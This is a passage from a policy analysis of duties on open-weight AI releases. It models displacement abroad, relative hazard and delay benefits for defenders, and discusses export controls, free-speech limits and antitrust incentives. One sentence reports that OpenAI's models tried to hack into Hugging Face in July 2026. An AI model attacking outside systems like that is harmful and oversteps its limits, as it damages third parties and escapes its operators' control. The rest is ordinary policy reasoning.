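The low values of s come from other industries. Apps that disappeared after the GDPR had accounted for 3.3% of use, which gives 0.97 for filing. One in seven German developers surveyed had removed an app, which gives 0.86 for published evaluation. Europe's field trials of modified crops fell by 76% around the freeze on approvals, which gives 0.24 for a power to block. The high value for filing is based on there being no known departures because of SB 53 or the AI Act.

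For filing, e could be zero because SB 53 mostly required large companies to do what they already claimed to do. The zero for published evaluation is based on Kimi K3, which was released on schedule. Moonshot's later filtering suggests a value of 0.1. This is the high value for published evaluation but the middle value for a power to block, because officials could insist on a change that publicity alone might not produce.

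The low displacement rate comes from China's ban on Bitcoin mining, and the middle rate comes from the American age-verification laws. Full replacement is an assumption that favours the relocation argument.

Relative hazard has the weakest basis. A value of 0.9 represents a foreign developer that filters its data when the home developer would not have, and is based on Moonshot's two scores. A value of 1.3 represents a replacement one step more capable than the lost release. It is based on the joint test, where Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser flaws and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The high value is not based on any measurement.

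The next table gives total harm for each duty. A number below 1 means less harm than without the duty.

| Duty | Best combination | All middle values | Only d high | Only r high | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Published evaluation | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Evaluation with power to block | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.52 |

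With middle values, all three duties reduce harm, and the power to block reduces it most. But its effect also depends most on what happens abroad. The power to block makes the world less safe if either d or r takes its high value. The evaluation duty does so only if both are high, and the filing duty only if both are high and e is low.

The best result for the power to block, 0.37, is an unrealistic goal. It comes from losing three quarters of the domestic sources of harm, and the formula ignores the good that the lost releases would have done.

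Rearranged, the formula gives the change in harm as (1 − s)(dr − 1) − se. The term se is harm avoided, so a duty can increase harm only if dr is greater than 1, however many developers leave. The values of s and e mostly determine how large the effect is.

Since d can't exceed 1, whether a duty raises or lowers net safety depends mainly on the relative hazard, r. With the other quantities at their middle values, a power to block lowers net safety if r is above about 2.5, published evaluation does if r is above 3.9, and filing does if r is above 6. It is hard to judge from test scores whether a replacement could be that much more hazardous. On the browser flaws, Kimi K3 scored a third higher than GLM-5.2. But in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 solved challenges in a set where GLM-5.2 had solved none, although neither model had a verified success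 on the company's hardest set. An attack that fails at the last step may do no damage, so a modest gain in ability could greatly increase harm. For the same reason, Moonshot's filtering might prevent much more than a tenth of the harm, or almost none.

### When an equal foreign model already exists

A lost release often would not have given people anything new, but these estimates count every one as if it would have. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, 2026, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was more capable on general measures, so blocking Ergo would have denied attackers very little. They would also have gained very little if Amazon had withheld Ergo and a foreign company had published an equivalent model.

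The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will remain available whether or not the United States restricts its own developers. Just Security similarly notes that Chinese companies kept publishing increasingly capable models despite American chip controls. This is a good reason to expect little benefit from blocking a weaker American model. It also means that filing and evaluation duties can't be responsible for most of the harm foreign models do, since those models would be available anyway. Each side of the argument tends to use only one of these implications.

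GLM-5.2 came out on June 13, 2026, the day after the government's order against Anthropic. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that it performed within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of their price. Some of Anthropic's customers may have switched to it, but Z.ai could not have trained it in a day, so it does not count as an additional release caused by the order.

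In January 2025 the US Commerce Department wrote this kind of comparison into a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the rule exempted open models and any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open model. Officials saw little point in controlling the export of something that foreigners could already download in another form. A later article in Tech Policy Press reports that the department does not currently enforce the requirement.

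The existence of an equally capable closed model changes less. The Wilson Center argues that closed models can give people much of the same information, but their hosts can watch for misuse and ban customers. Open models can also be far cheaper. AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. That difference would matter to an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets.

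### What a delay gives defenders

Blocking a release matters more if the domestic model is ahead of every open model abroad. Suppose an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones. A foreign open model would match it in roughly four to seven months, going by the lags that AISI and Epoch AI measured in 2026. Blocking the release would therefore delay attackers' access but not prevent it.

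Delaying attackers' access to a model can prevent a disproportionate share of the harm they would cause. Suppose attackers with the model cause 10 units of harm a month until defenders have spent four months repairing their software, and 2 units a month after that. Over two years without a block, attackers cause 40 units in the first four months and 40 in the remaining twenty. Blocking their access for the first four months, while defenders make repairs, prevents half the harm in a sixth of the period, because attackers miss the months when defenders are least prepared. If defenders make no repairs, the same block reduces harm by only a sixth, from 240 units to 200.

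Defenders therefore need to use the time well, which requires a capable model. The companies behind the July open letter wanted defenders to have models as good as the attackers', but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks this is not enough. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish their repairs, so defenders need a better model first.

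Withholding the weights achieves that only for defenders who can get the closed model. A large bank probably can, but a small hospital or a volunteer software project may not be able to. Some defenders also use open models by choice. When OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open models to help fight off the attack, according to The Decoder. A government that delays an open release could reduce this disadvantage by paying for defenders' access to closed models in the meantime.

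A four-month delay helps less against some other dangers, such as biological weapons. Companies can repair software in days or weeks, but no country can build vaccine stockpiles or a new system for screening orders of genetic material that quickly. The Wilson Center argues that the main obstacles to making biological and chemical weapons are skill, laboratories, equipment and materials, which models don't supply. If so, an open release adds less biological danger than the model's answers suggest. But if a model does remove an important obstacle, the delay would have to last years to help as much as a few months does in cybersecurity.

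### Designs that reduce displacement

A market-based duty removes the incentive to move. If foreign developers test their models to keep American or European customers, relative hazard also falls. The main objection is that local users lose out when foreign developers refuse to test. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions on Chinese open models would do more harm to the American start-ups and other businesses that have built on them than to the leading laboratories. That paper concerns restricted access, which is harsher than a testing requirement. But if a developer with no revenue at stake ignored the requirement, only law-abiding users would lose the model.

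Governments can avoid some of this by regulating hosts and cloud providers. The Manhattan Institute notes that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI can offer Chinese models to their own customers because the weights are public. Courts can reach these hosts' offices and revenue even when they can't reach the developer's. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to a model are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Gomes would also hold computing providers liable if they fail to check their customers properly.

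If cloud providers had to monitor their customers, attackers could still use their own machines. Gomes points to free programs that run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no host can see what people do. The largest open models still need expensive hardware that many attackers would have to rent, so a duty on cloud providers would affect the most dangerous models more than small ones. Monitoring customers would also take away some of the privacy that makes open models attractive.

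High thresholds keep more small developers in the market, and so raise s. They also partly address the concern that regulation could favour established companies, because start-ups below the threshold would be exempt. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies favour more scrutiny of open models, which would help them against competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that this could be regulatory capture. However, a capable model can fall below a threshold based on computation, as DeepSeek-V3 probably does in the EU. A threshold based on the best existing open model would track ability more closely, but it would share the weakness of DeepSeek's tiers.

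A government could instead pay for the tests. At $900,000 each, twenty evaluations a year would cost $18 million, and small developers such as Arcee would benefit most. Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for Amazon's tests, so the government could charge developers a fee that rises with revenue. A more serious objection is that an underfunded public tester would make developers wait, which many would find worse than paying for the tests themselves.

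Mutual recognition would let a developer take one test and use the result in several countries. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can agree on methods and publish a common result. But if each country accepts every other country's certificates, developers will choose the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, governments would need a shared minimum test. Officials would also have to trust foreign evaluators with models that their own country might consider national security secrets.

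An international agreement would reduce both the displacement rate and relative hazard, because a foreign replacement would have to pass the same test. The Wire China (2026) argues that the United States and China have a common interest in one. A serious incident involving an open model could turn the public in both countries against all such models, and rules that each country makes alone will become harder to align later. Webster reports that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for AI to be open, secure and controllable, so Chinese policy leaves some room for an agreement. But neither government could easily verify what the other's companies had tested, and negotiations could take far longer than the few months by which open models trail closed ones.

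### Where export controls can work

The June order against Anthropic was an export control, and the government could try to use the same powers on open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can reduce the risk only if applied at the right chokepoints.

A chokepoint is a place where a government can stop something by dealing with a few companies. Advanced chips are one, since few companies make them and a chip can't be copied like a file. The developer's own servers are another while the weights remain private. After publication, the only chokepoints left are the hosts and cloud providers that run the model for other people. A control on open models must therefore apply before release, so it amounts to requiring approval to publish. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, an article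 in Just Security, objects that a developer required to check every customer could not publish openly, and that restricting foreigners' access does nothing about misuse at home.

The law is unclear even for a hosted model. The later Tech Policy Press article explains that export law traditionally covers things that cross a border, but when a foreigner uses Fable, the weights stay on American servers.

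The June order also had some of the effects that the relocation argument predicts, although it was far harsher than an evaluation duty. An article in Lawfare reports that foreign companies used the order to promote their own products. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open models so that they could control their own fate. The article predicts that the loss of trust will outlast the order. Cody thinks the government gave way because similar abilities remained available elsewhere, though Anthropic's additional safeguards may have mattered as much. The episode is better evidence about users than about developers, since nobody is known to have moved development abroad because of it.

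### Free-speech limits on licensing weights

The US Constitution may limit a power to block the release of model weights. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before somebody speaks, so the limit depends largely on whether publishing weights is a form of speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. One reason to treat them differently, given by Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, is that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine.

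Another article in Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expression. A court that accepted this would apply strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show that its rule served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing attacks on hospitals would probably be a compelling interest, but officials might struggle to show that blocking a release was necessary if an equivalent foreign model was already online.

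Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests what these might be. In that case, the Supreme Court said that a film censor had to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow a prompt court ruling. For open models, that could mean a deadline of perhaps 30 days, after which a developer could publish unless officials had shown a judge evidence of danger.

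Such limits would also reduce displacement, because a developer facing a short and predictable wait has less reason to leave or keep its weights private. But evaluators who ran out of time would have to let a poorly tested model through. A filing duty avoids most of this problem because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing, although a company could still object to a law that compels it to make public statements about safety.

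### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes to reward developers for releasing tested open models. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can work together on security threats. Under the institute's proposal, a laboratory that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

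The protection could be valuable. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may discourage laboratories from testing models together and sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly be beneficial. A laboratory that moved abroad or stopped publishing would lose the protection, whereas under an ordinary duty it would escape a burden. The proposal could also draw users away from Chinese models by giving them a regular American alternative.

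The effect on safety would depend on which models the laboratories published. A release no more capable than the best existing open model would add little danger, and users might gain from better testing. A release more capable than every other open model would give defenders less time to prepare, even if it had passed its evaluation. A fixed schedule could make this worse, since a laboratory that had promised a model by a certain date would press evaluators to finish on time.

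The laboratories might also decline. They keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear competitors will distill them. A rule that let the largest AI companies cooperate more closely could also increase their market power, unless it allowed this only for safety and security work.
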